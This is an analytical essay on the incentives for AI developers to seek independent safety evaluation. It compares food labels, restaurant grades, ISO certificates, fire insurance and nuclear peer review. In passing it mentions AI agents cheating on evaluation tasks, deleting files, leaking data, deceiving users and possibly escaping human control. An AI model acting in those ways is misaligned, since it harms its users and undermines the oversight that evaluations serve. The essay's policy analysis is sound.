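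If disclosure costs 34, no developer discloses first, because even the best one would raise its price by only 32.5 over the average. But if customers already expect the developers at 90 and 70 to disclose, they assume a value of 35 for any developer that stays silent. Those two keep 56 and 36 after paying, which is more than the 35 they would get by staying silent, so both continue to disclose. The same companies with the same costs can therefore all stay silent or have the top two disclose, depending on what customers expect.

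One developer disclosing first helps, but it may not be enough to make others follow. If the best developer discloses at a small loss, perhaps out of conviction, it has no reason to stop, because it keeps 56 and customers would now assume 46.7 if it fell silent. The next developer would keep only 36 by disclosing, so it stays silent. A temporary fall in costs can do more. If free help from an evaluator cut the cost to 20 for a year, both developers would disclose, and both would continue after the cost returned to 34. A scandal could have the same effect if it led customers to assume less than 36 for any silent developer.

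The example also suggests why developers may prefer that nobody starts disclosing. If none of the four discloses, each receives 57.5. If two disclose at a cost of 34 each, the best keeps 56, the next 36 and the other two 35 each, so every developer is worse off. Society gains only if customers use the information to make better choices or if developers respond by becoming safer.

### Evidence from food labels, health plans and restaurants

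Low-fat salad dressings fit the theory fairly well. Before a 1990 US law made nutrition labels compulsory on most foods, producers could choose whether to use them. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, combined label information with supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. All the low-fat dressings already had labels, while most of the higher-fat ones did not. Dranove and Jin point out that the unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat, and that the fattest lost significant sales once they had to carry a label. This resembles the example in which disclosure stops partway, but labels are cheap to print, so cost can explain only some of it. Many shoppers probably never treated a missing label as a warning, because if they had assumed the worst, the fattest dressings would have had few sales left to lose.

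Health plans are a better comparison for AI because disclosure was expensive and an outside body checked the plans. Jin (2005), in *Competition and disclosure incentives*, studied American health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that restrict which doctors a patient can see. From 1991, an HMO could ask a nonprofit, the National Committee for Quality Assurance, to inspect and accredit it. The application cost $10,000 and preparation another $20,000 to $90,000, and the committee published denials as well as passes. By the end of 1998, 36% of HMOs, covering 69% of HMO patients, had applied.

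Jin compared about 3,000 counties over eight years and adjusted for differences in cost and demand. In counties with more HMOs, the first application for accreditation came earlier, but a smaller share of HMOs applied overall. Jin's explanation is that HMOs used accreditation to stand out, which works less well when rivals are accredited too. Disclosure by some HMOs in these crowded markets therefore seems to have made it less attractive to the rest, whereas in the example of the four developers each disclosure makes the next one more attractive. Jin stresses that these are correlations, since something else could affect both the number of HMOs and their willingness to disclose. Still, they make it doubtful that every AI developer will want an evaluator once a few have one. Some might advertise their evaluations while others compete on price.

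Restaurants offer the best data on how customers respond to published results. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving each restaurant a hygiene grade card after its next inspection. Some cities made restaurants display the card at once, while others left display voluntary for a time. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection scores and tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had no measurable effect on its revenue. With compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by about 1% for those with a C. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Some of that increase probably came from lenient inspectors, because an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score for an A.

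Scores rose almost as much where display was voluntary. Unravelling could explain this, but these restaurants may also have expected display to become compulsory soon. Revenue data suggest a weaker effect, since under voluntary display Jin and Leslie could not distinguish the gains of restaurants with an A from those of restaurants with a B, a C or no card. They suspect that customers did not know display was voluntary and thought a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection, which would have let restaurants hide poor grades without arousing suspicion.

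The study's most famous finding has not held up. Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory grade cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced, so admissions were already falling. The original method also showed an apparent benefit in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their comparison with the whole of California but acknowledged that the decline was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so the evidence that restaurants and customers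 responded to the grades stands, but the evidence that fewer people fell ill is weak. Similarly, published safety scores for AI could rise without AI causing less harm.

Maricopa County, Arizona, later came much closer to the conditions that Grossman and Milgrom assumed. From October 2011, inspectors asked each restaurant before inspecting it whether it wanted a grade. If it refused, the county's website listed it as "not participating", although anyone could work out the grade from the violations posted there. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that restaurants accepted a grade in only 58% of inspections. Nearly half of those that refused would have earned an A. The cleanest A restaurants were less likely to accept than those that barely qualified for an A.

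Bederson and colleagues explain this partly by countersignalling, in which a firm with an excellent reputation shows its confidence by going without the badge. A developer known for safety could likewise skip an evaluation without alarming its customers. Countersignalling could explain Anthropic's decision to leave the UK AI Security Institute out of testing for Mythos 5.1, but so could a tight launch schedule, and there is no public evidence to show which was the reason.

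### When the certifier sets its own price

Unravelling depends on the certifier, the body that attests to a firm's quality, reporting what it finds. In 1999 the economist Alessandro Lizzeri modelled a certifier that has no competitors and chooses both its fee and how much to reveal to maximise its profit. He found that it may reveal almost nothing.

The four developers can illustrate why. Suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to anyone who pays, and customers assume that a developer without one has the worst quality, 20. If all four buy the certificate, customers pay 57.5 for a certified developer. Each developer will then pay up to 37.5 to avoid looking like the worst, and the certifier collects 150. If it instead published exact qualities for a flat fee, its best fee would be 30, which three developers would pay, for a total of 90. The uninformative certificate earns more because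 weak developers will pay to share the reputation of strong ones. Customers' suspicion of silent developers forces disclosure in Grossman's model, but in Lizzeri's it makes an uninformative certificate worth buying.

The result depends on how the certifier can charge. Dranove and Jin cite later work in which a monopoly certifier may reveal everything if its fee can vary with the quality it certifies. In *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), a regulator that wants buyers to learn as much as possible would choose a less precise test than a profit-seeking certifier would, because more sellers would then take the test and disclose the result.

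METR takes no money from developers, so it has no fee to maximise. But it needs their cooperation, and in exchange it left some information out of its *Frontier Risk Report*, including comparisons between the companies. This could be sensible, since a vaguer report on four companies may tell the public more than a specific report on one. But customers can't tell which of the four is safest, so the safest has little to gain commercially from taking part. Evaluators that charge developers are closer to Lizzeri's case, but they have competitors, so a developer can shop for a favourable verdict.

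### What AI customers can learn from a safety result

Unravelling also needs customers who notice a safety result, understand it and pay more for a good one. Nobody seems to have published a study of AI customers in 2025 or 2026 comparable to the restaurant research, which used tax records to link grades to revenue. Anthropic named its evaluators near the top of the launch page for Opus 5.5, so it presumably thought some readers would care, but those readers could as easily be officials or journalists as customers.

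Studies of other markets find that customers respond unevenly to published ratings. In one that Dranove and Jin describe, ratings led only 0.7% of retired US federal employees to change their health plan. Employees of General Motors responded to overall ratings of health plans but not to the specific measures. Presentation can make a large difference. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher scores. A plain alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. AI developers mostly publish safety findings in long technical documents, which few customers are likely to read closely. Milgrom's customer with limited attention would see only the results the developer chose to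 put on the launch page, and would have to remember to be suspicious about any that were left out.

AI safety results are also hard to compare. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed more than twentyfold, depending on how METR treated cheating. Evaluators get different access from different developers, so a report that finds no problems may reflect a safer model or a less thorough test. Customers want different things, too. A long time horizon worries a safety researcher but appeals to a company that wants an agent to finish its software projects, and a biologist may prefer a model that refuses fewer questions. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when buyers' tastes vary enough, even a high-quality firm may not disclose its quality when disclosure is free.

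Publishing a good result can even hurt the developer. Dranove and Jin give the example of a cigarette company with a less harmful brand, which still has reason to keep quiet because any discussion of harm puts people off smoking altogether. Similarly, a developer that advertised an independent finding that its agents rarely deceive users would be telling many customers for the first time that agents sometimes do.

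### Harm to people who are not customers

Better labels would not solve a deeper problem with relying on customers, who get the full benefit of a capable model but bear only a tiny part of the danger. Someone who eats at a dirty restaurant risks their own health, so they have a reason to pay for hygiene. But most victims of an engineered pandemic or of an AI system that escaped human control would not be customers of the developer responsible.

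Suppose a precaution reduces the expected damage from a model by $800 million, spread evenly over eight billion people, or ten cents each. A selfish customer would pay at most ten cents extra for the safer model, and probably less, because the model will exist whether or not that customer buys it. Some customers care about strangers and would pay more, but the extra amount would still reflect their generosity rather than the size of the harm.

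If customers in the four-developer example paid for only a tenth of each developer's safety quality, prices would range from 2 to 9 instead of 20 to 90. Any disclosure cost above about 4.3 would then stop all four from disclosing, even if customers fully understood every result and expected the best developers to disclose. At the original prices, two of them could still disclose at a cost of 34.

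Food labelling gives some support to this argument. Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff conclude in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* that mandatory labels are usually better at filling gaps in what buyers know than at reducing harm to others, such as environmental damage. Voluntary labels should be no better at reducing such harm, because they depend even more on what buyers will pay for.

The argument applies more strongly to some safety tests than to others. An agent that cheats on a programming task, deletes files or leaks data harms the company that uses it, so METR's findings about cheating are useful to anyone who pays for software work. Customers therefore have much more reason to reward tests of reliability and security than tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. But OpenAI gave access to SecureBio, which tests for biological misuse, as well as to METR. Either its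 customers care about biological misuse more than their own interest suggests, or OpenAI had another audience in mind. Governments, employees and investors can treat a developer better or worse depending on what they believe about its safety, and Milgrom's reasoning applies to sceptical officials as well as to customers. Governments also have reason to care about harm to people who never bought the product.

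### Whether anyone punishes silence

When a developer publishes no evaluation, officials and customers cannot tell why. The developer may have refused an evaluation, received a bad result, or avoided testing for some danger and so have nothing to report. Developers with bad results can therefore go unnoticed among the others. Restaurant customers in Los Angeles had the same difficulty when a grade card was missing. Maricopa County solved this problem by marking on its website each restaurant that refused a grade. No such list of refusals exists for AI developers.

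Companies in METR's pilot could leave silently after seeing their private reports, which made silence even harder to interpret than in Maricopa, where restaurants had to choose before the inspector looked. The option to leave probably made it easier for cautious companies to join, much like the temporary fall in costs in the example, and it may have helped bring in Meta. But if METR kept the option permanently, the public would see only the evaluations that companies were willing to finish, and a company could drop out without consequence.

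The press sometimes exposes a refusal, as it did with Mythos 5.1, but there is no public sign that customers bought less of the model. A large customer could avoid guessing why a developer lacks a certificate by buying only from developers that have one.

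## Customers and insurers that require a certificate

When a customer makes a certificate a condition of purchase, the supplier compares the cost of the certificate with the business it would otherwise lose, so getting certified can make sense even if no buyer will pay more for a certified product. Suppose a parts maker earns $50,000 a year from each of five customers, and a certificate costs $187,000 and lasts three years. Refusing to get certified would lose it $150,000 over three years if one customer insists on the certificate and $300,000 if two do, so it gets certified only when at least two insist. It can then show the same certificate to the other three customers, who can start requiring it without losing the parts maker as a supplier.

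The price and the three-year term come from ISO 9000, a family of quality standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). To get a certificate, a firm documents how it controls its designs, purchasing, production and inspection, and an accredited outside auditor checks that the firm works that way. The auditor doesn't judge the quality of the finished product. *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) puts the average cost of a certificate in 1996 at about $187,000 and the time needed at nine months to over two years.

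### How ISO 9000 spread through trade

British firms held 60% of the world's ISO 9000 certificates in September 1993. By the end of 1998 the world total had grown from about 47,000 to 272,000, and the British share had fallen to 22%. China went from 35 certificates to 8,245 over the same period. *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* tests a common explanation for this spread, that European firms got certificates first and then required them of their suppliers, including those abroad. Once the standard had reached a country this way, firms that didn't export to Europe adopted it too.

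In a 1991 survey that Guler and colleagues cite, more than half of the large firms in five European countries required certified supplies. Many governments also came to require certificates from their contractors.

Guler and colleagues measured the effect in 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. They used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely, and compared each country with itself over time to remove the influence of lasting national differences. For each country, they added up the previous year's certificates in its trading partners, multiplying each partner's number by the square of that partner's share of the country's trade. A partner with 10,000 certificates adds 2,500 to the total if it accounts for half of the country's trade, but only 100 if it accounts for a tenth. Their coefficients imply the following effects.

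| A 10% rise in | Implied rise in a country's certificates |
|---|---|
| Certificates among its trading partners, weighted as above | 7.1% |
| Government consumption as a share of the economy | 4.5% |
| Foreign investment stock as a share of the economy | 3.6% |
| Certificates in countries that trade in similar goods | 1.4% |

The first row is the best evidence that certificates spread along trade links, and the result held when the researchers tried other statistical methods. The result for government consumption was weaker and lost statistical significance in one of those checks. But trade links spread advice and habits as well as customers' demands, and Guler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these influences. Their data also begin six years after the first certificates, so they offer little evidence about what persuaded the earliest adopters.

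### Environmental certificates and distant buyers

ISO 14001, launched in 1996, applies the same approach to environmental management. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, studied 108 countries from 1996 to 2002 and found that firms took up ISO 14001 more where their country's main export markets had already adopted it. Trade could therefore raise environmental standards, whereas critics of globalisation had feared it would push countries to lower them.

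Berliner and Prakash, in *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* (2013), extended the data to 129 countries and the years 1997 to 2009, and found that the effect depended on the exporter's own government. In a country about as corrupt as Nigeria or Paraguay, exporting to markets with many certificates rather than few (one standard deviation above the average rather than one below) was associated with 3.27 more certified sites, compared with a median of 18 sites per country. Countries no more corrupt than Slovenia showed no significant increase. Berliner and Prakash attribute this to foreign buyers trusting environmental law where it is well enforced and asking for a private certificate where it isn't. Carmakers including General Motors, Ford and BMW required their overseas suppliers to have a certificate.

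Journals tend to publish positive results, which could exaggerate the link between exporting and certification. In *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, Liston-Heyes and Heyes pooled the published studies and found substantial bias of this kind, but the link remained after they corrected for it.

The reason behind the finding could also apply to AI, although corruption itself is a poor guide to where AI buyers might want certificates. An outside check is most useful to a customer when it can't inspect the supplier and no regulator does so reliably. Most customers of frontier developers are in that position.

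### Whether certified firms performed better

Buyers who require a certificate usually want better conduct, but the evidence that certification improves conduct is mixed. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, studied American manufacturing sites from 1995 to 2001, separating those that ran an environmental management system from those that also had it certified to ISO 14001. Sites with a system polluted less the following year. Certification brought no significant further improvement, although most sites had been certified only briefly. Certified sites also had worse environmental records than others in their industry. This looks like adverse selection, in which a voluntary programme attracts the firms that most need its reputation.

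Suppliers to the car industry were much more likely than other sites to get the certificate, but no more likely to run an environmental management system. Carmakers' demands therefore seem to have spread certification more than the systems it is meant to certify. King and colleagues still think the certificate is useful, because certified sites were more likely to have a working system and distant buyers have few other ways to check whether a site has one.

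Other studies are more favourable. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations among about 3,700 American facilities. In *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they linked a 1% rise in a country's certificates to a small fall in sulphur dioxide, of about 0.064%. Their *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014) found that the effect on pollution depended on how strict a country's own regulation was. Berliner and Prakash note that auditors reportedly seldom fail the firms that pay them, which is a reason for caution about all such audits.

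The commercial benefits are clearer. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, matched Californian firms that adopted ISO 9001, the main quality standard in the family, with similar firms that didn't, and found that the adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Blyde (2025) found that an ISO 14001 certificate made Ecuadorian firms more likely to start exporting but did not increase how much they exported. Song and Sam (2018), in *Does ISO Adoption boost Export Performance?*, found that South Korean industries with more ISO 14001 certificates exported more to the United States but not to China. A certificate seems mainly to help a firm start selling, and only to buyers who ask for one. If AI customers required evaluations, developers would probably get them, but might do no more than the requirement specified.

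### Fire insurers and the electrical laboratory

An insurer has a stronger reason than most customers to care whether a safety test is any good, because it pays when something goes wrong. Proponents of AI insurance often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American testing organisation whose mark appears on many electrical products.

UL began with the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, where the Palace of Electricity displayed 100,000 Edison light bulbs. According to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, fires kept breaking out in the cheap jute covering the building, and the city's worried fire insurers turned to William Henry Merrill, a young electrical inspector. The fair ended without a major electrical fire, as UL Research Institutes' *Our History* records, and Merrill stayed in Chicago to open a laboratory with $350 of equipment. He signed his first test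 report on 24 March 1894. Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between UL Then and Now?* says the laboratory first tested a non-combustible insulating material and traces its origins to a bureau of the national fire insurers' organisation.

The insurers also needed a common standard to test against. By the mid-1890s the United States had more than five national standards for electrical safety, which confused manufacturers and insurers. In 1896 a conference of interested organisations sent a draft code to more than 1,200 people in America and Europe. The National Board of Fire Underwriters then replaced its own rules with the resulting code, as PASS National recounts. In 1903 UL published its first safety standard, for tin-clad fire doors, and it has published more than 1,700 since, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*. Fees from the firms whose products it tested later funded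 UL, so the cost moved from the insurers to the manufacturers. By 1998, more than 14 billion new products a year carried UL's mark.

Three conditions made this arrangement workable. Insurers could measure fire damage in money. They also had plenty of claims to learn from. If an insurer covers 100,000 buildings and faulty wiring burns 200 of them a year, it will notice within a year or two if a safer kind of wire halves that number. Finally, an insurer could refuse to cover a building with untested wiring, or charge more for it, which gave the owner a reason to buy tested products. Owners often needed cover, because few lenders would accept an uninsured building as security.

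Most of the published history comes from UL itself. It is good evidence that insurers wanted the tests, but it doesn't show how many fires the tests prevented.

### What the AI certificates check

The closest AI equivalent of ISO 9000 is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. An organisation that wants a certificate needs an AI policy, named people responsible for it, and procedures for assessing risks and effects on individuals and society. It must also audit itself and correct any problems it finds. As with ISO 9000, an outside auditor checks the management system.

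In November 2024, Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate covering four of its AI services, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Microsoft has one for its Copilot assistant, and Google has one for its cloud services. Certificates spread faster than frontier evaluations did. Microsoft got its certificate when no independent evaluation of its own models was on public record.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might confirm that a developer has a procedure for assessing the risk of biological misuse, that someone is in charge of it and that staff followed it. The auditor would not test the model itself, which SecureBio does. The standard does not limit what a model can do, so a developer could meet every requirement and still release a model that helps people make pathogens, provided it had assessed the risk and decided to accept it.

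AIUC-1 is more like Merrill's laboratory. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up whose founders include a former METR executive and an early Anthropic employee, launched it in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. A certified company needs technical safeguards as well as policies, and outside testers must regularly attack its agents to check whether the safeguards work. The start-up also arranges insurance for certified companies, at a price that depends partly on the test results.

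This improves on checking paperwork, but AIUC-1 mostly covers the product a business buys, such as a customer-service agent. It tests for failures such as leaked data, invented refund policies and harmful replies. Its section on society also requires precautions against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. But the standard doesn't require the developer of the underlying model to give evaluators a version without safety training, let alone admit them to its offices. An agent company could earn the certificate while knowing little about how the developer tested the model.

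### What large buyers of AI ask for

Large companies routinely ask software suppliers for evidence of good information security, usually an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 audit report. Some now ask for ISO/IEC 42001 as well. No large company seems to have said publicly that it will buy only from developers whose models an independent evaluator has tested for catastrophic risks.

The US government has not used its purchasing power in this way either. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to write an assessment of its effects. This duty falls on the agency and concerns its own use of the AI, for example whether a system that screens benefit claims makes too many mistakes. That July the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and its announcement did not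 mention outside safety evaluation as a condition. At the time, xAI had no published evaluation by a named independent evaluator.

One likely reason is bargaining power. Guler and colleagues expected buyers to impose a standard when suppliers depend on them, as small parts makers depend on a carmaker. In frontier AI, buyers often depend on the suppliers instead. Only a few developers make the most capable models, and a customer that rejected one of these developers over a missing evaluation might have to use a weaker model than its competitors. The buyers with the most influence may be cloud companies that resell other developers' models, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But these companies also train their own models, and they would find it awkward to avoid a requirement they imposed on others.

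A second reason, as with voluntary disclosure, is that the benefit goes mostly to people other than the buyer. The carmakers that asked for ISO 14001 were also addressing harm to others, but campaigners and consumers could blame them for a polluting supplier. A bank might face no such blame if its AI supplier caused a disaster elsewhere. This reason doesn't apply to governments, because their job is to protect the public, so a purchasing rule from a large government is probably the most promising version of this route.

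### Catastrophes without a claims history

Insurers could in principle require AI developers to be evaluated, which customers have not done. Developers do buy insurance, but far too little to cover a disaster. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. Weeks later the newspaper reported that several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Insurers' refusal of cover helped UL because owners could regain it by fitting tested equipment, but an insurer that excludes AI altogether gives nobody a reason to be evaluated.

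Insurers would struggle to set such a condition for catastrophic risks because they have no claims to learn from. They would learn very little from ten years without a catastrophe, since even a risk of 26% a year would leave about a one in twenty chance of that happening. An insurer therefore couldn't use its own records to distinguish a reckless developer from a careful one, or to find out whether METR's tests predict losses. Models also change so quickly that ten years of records would mostly describe obsolete systems.

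Insurers also have little financial reason to require evaluations that prevent losses far above their policy limits. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and an evaluation programme costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. The programme would prevent an average of $500 million of damage a year, far more than it costs. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $300 million would save only $150,000 a year on average, and would never demand the programme on those grounds. It couldn't raise the limit to match the damage, because no insurer has $1 trillion. The developer's owners have more to lose, since a disaster could bankrupt the company, but that is true with or without insurance.

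Insurers also rely on losses being mostly independent, so that premiums from the many customers without a loss pay for the few who have one. A fault in a widely used model could hit thousands of policyholders on the same day. Fire insurers faced the same danger, and the Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted dozens of them.

Proponents have an answer to each difficulty. Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, the founders of the company behind AIUC-1, argue in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025) that insurers have a rare incentive to judge risk accurately, because they lose customers if they charge too much and lose money on claims if they charge too little. Insurers already cover hurricanes and terrorism partly by modelling events that have seldom or never happened. They can also learn from the claims that smaller AI failures will produce, much as cyber insurers began to require stronger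 login checks after a wave of ransomware claims.

The reply is convincing for ordinary failures but weaker for catastrophes, because the precautions that prevent leaked data and bad refunds may do nothing to stop a model from helping to make a pathogen. Insurers also have less incentive to be accurate when a mistake might not show up for decades, since one that charges too little for a rare disaster will look more successful than its rivals until the disaster happens.

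Proponents of insurance for AI developers use nuclear power as a model for covering the largest losses. Cristian Trout argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that developers should have to carry insurance against catastrophe, as reactor operators do, and that insurers would then model the risks, monitor their clients and press for stricter regulation. A 1957 American law requires each nuclear site to have private cover, which stood at $500 million in 2024. If an accident costs more, all the reactor operators contribute to a shared pool of about $16 billion, and the law limits their liability beyond that.

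This arrangement has lasted for decades, but it depends on forcing operators to take part, and the public still bears the risk of losses larger than the pool. The pool may be its most useful feature for AI. Because every operator has to help pay for an accident at any plant, each has a financial reason to care how safely the others run theirs.

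## Industry clubs and peer review

American reactor operators share the cost of an accident, and they also inspect one another's plants through an organisation they founded in 1979. AI developers could do something similar, since most of the people who understand frontier models work for them. They would write a safety standard together, check that each member follows it and expel those that don't. Many of the other industries that have tried this wrote a standard but didn't check compliance or expel members who broke it.

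### Why members are tempted to cheat

Potoski and Prakash, who studied the effects of ISO 14001, describe voluntary programmes as clubs. Members take on costs that the law does not require, such as buying cleaner equipment, and in return share a good reputation among customers, officials and neighbours. One member's use of that reputation does not reduce what is available to the others, and the club can withhold it from firms that haven't joined.

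But a member can benefit from the club's reputation without taking the precautions that earn it. Suppose a club has ten members, and its safety precautions cost each of them $6 million a year. Each member that takes the precautions improves the club's reputation by an amount worth $1 million to every member. If all ten comply, each gets $10 million of reputation for $6 million, a gain of $4 million. A member that quietly stops saves $6 million and loses only $1 million of reputation, so its gain rises to $9 million. If all ten stop, none of them gains anything.

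If the club inspects its members and expels cheats, who then get nothing, a member still does better on average by cheating unless the chance of being caught is above five in nine, or about 56%. Even perfect inspections would not deter cheating if the club never expelled anyone.

Potoski and Prakash call these enforcement tools "swords". A club with a strong sword requires outside audits, publishes the results and punishes members that fail. ISO 14001 has a weak sword because it requires audits but doesn't make firms publish the results. A strong sword makes the club's name more valuable but discourages firms that fear they would fail from joining, so a club often has to choose between being strict and being large.

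### The chemical industry's programme

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Jennifer Nash writes that American trade associations have written environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe, and after Bhopal the chemical industry was both. Its main American association launched Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes covered subjects such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. Companies reported their own progress to the association, and no outsider had to check these reports. Through the 1990s the association expelled no members for breaking the codes.

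King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories must report their emissions, to follow about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared plants of similar size that made similar products. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to the programme. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. Lenox later made a stronger claim to a student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle, which reported in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that members' progress was significantly slower than the industry's.

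The companies chose whether to join, so the comparison can't fully separate the programme's effect from whatever made them join. But dirty plants usually have more cheap improvements left to make, so members' slow progress is harder to excuse.

Responsible Care also covered accidents. In two studies published in 2013, the economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found that the programme caused members' plants to emit about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants, but that members' plants had far fewer accidents. If both results are right, the programme worked best against accidents, the kind of event that had led to its creation. An explosion makes the news and embarrasses every chemical company, which a little extra pollution from one plant rarely does. An AI club might likewise do more to prevent conspicuous incidents than to prevent harm that is hard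 to trace to a model.

Lenox and Nash (2003) looked for adverse selection in Responsible Care and the programmes of three other American trade associations, for forestry and paper companies, textile makers and chemical distributors. Responsible Care had attracted the more polluting firms in the chemical industry. The forestry programme, whose association was willing to expel companies that didn't comply, had attracted the cleaner firms in its industry. Four programmes in different industries are too few to prove that the threat of expulsion caused the difference, but the result is consistent with club theory, since a polluter has little reason to join a club that is likely to expel it.

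Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Firms therefore have a reason to want a good programme, but also to let others pay for it. King later advised, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and usually on outsiders to check compliance. The chemical association eventually required outside certification, so the results from the 1990s come from a weaker programme than the present one.

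### Reactor operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but it made the public afraid of every reactor in the country, and operators believed that another such accident anywhere could end the industry. Within nine months they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. The political scientist Joseph Rees described their response in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

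Roughly every two years, an INPO team spends about two weeks at each plant. The team includes staff on loan from other operators, who know what a well-run control room looks like. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade. Poor grades also cost money, because the operators' mutual insurer, which requires INPO membership, considers the grades when setting premiums.

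Even this was not always enough. Rees describes how INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left the following year. INPO had known about the problem but needed the regulator's power to close a plant before the owner would act.

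American reactors became more reliable in the 1980s, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. The regulator tightened its own rules over the same decade, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO, the industry's peer-review body. Peer inspectors can also miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, damage that both INPO and the regulator had missed.

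INPO shows that an evaluation can matter without being public. Its inspectors have very deep access and almost no freedom to publish, but the people who see their findings can raise a premium, replace a manager or close a plant. Without an insurer and a regulator behind INPO, the same secrecy would mostly protect the operators.

### Whether AI developers are hostages of each other

AI developers have some shared interest in preventing disasters, since one caused by a single company's model would probably bring new laws for all of them. But they also gain from each other's smaller failures, because a business that loses trust in one model can switch to a rival's the same day. A method for making agents more reliable is therefore worth money, which gives developers a reason not to share it. In 1979, most American electricity customers had only one possible supplier, so an operator lost nothing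 by teaching another how to run a plant safely.

Oil companies face a similar problem. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a presidential commission recommended that they create a safety institute modelled on INPO, and warned that it should be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby. The next year, the companies set up the Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute.

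The table compares three older bodies with two for frontier AI. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises American brokerage firms. Three developers plan to create the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

| Body | Membership | Who checks members | Penalties | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Condition of belonging to the trade association | Members report on themselves | None used | None in enforcing the codes |
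| INPO | Every US reactor operator | Visiting teams that include peers | Pressure from peers, higher premiums | A regulator can close plants |
| FINRA | Compulsory for most brokers that deal with the public | FINRA's own examiners | Fines, suspension, expulsion | A regulator approves the rules and reviews penalties |
| Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary | Nobody | None published | None |
| SAFA, as planned | Undecided | Outside testers and certified auditors | Not set out | None |

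### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum does very little regulating, although Harrison Dupré called it a "self-regulatory AI industry club" in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*. It publishes guidance on testing models and writing safety policies, and helps fund safety research. In 2025 its members also agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities they discover.

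In Potoski and Prakash's terms, the Forum has no sword, because it does not inspect its members, grade them or publish a list of those that follow its guidance. Membership also does not seem to require outside evaluation. Microsoft, a founder, has none on record for its own models, and Meta had been a member for almost a year when it released Llama 4 without any.

An industry club can still be useful. A developer that discovers a new way to get around safety filters may be glad to warn its rivals, because it will want the same warning from them later. Such exchanges need less enforcement than a demanding standard does, but they give a reluctant developer no reason to let an independent evaluator test its models.

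### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

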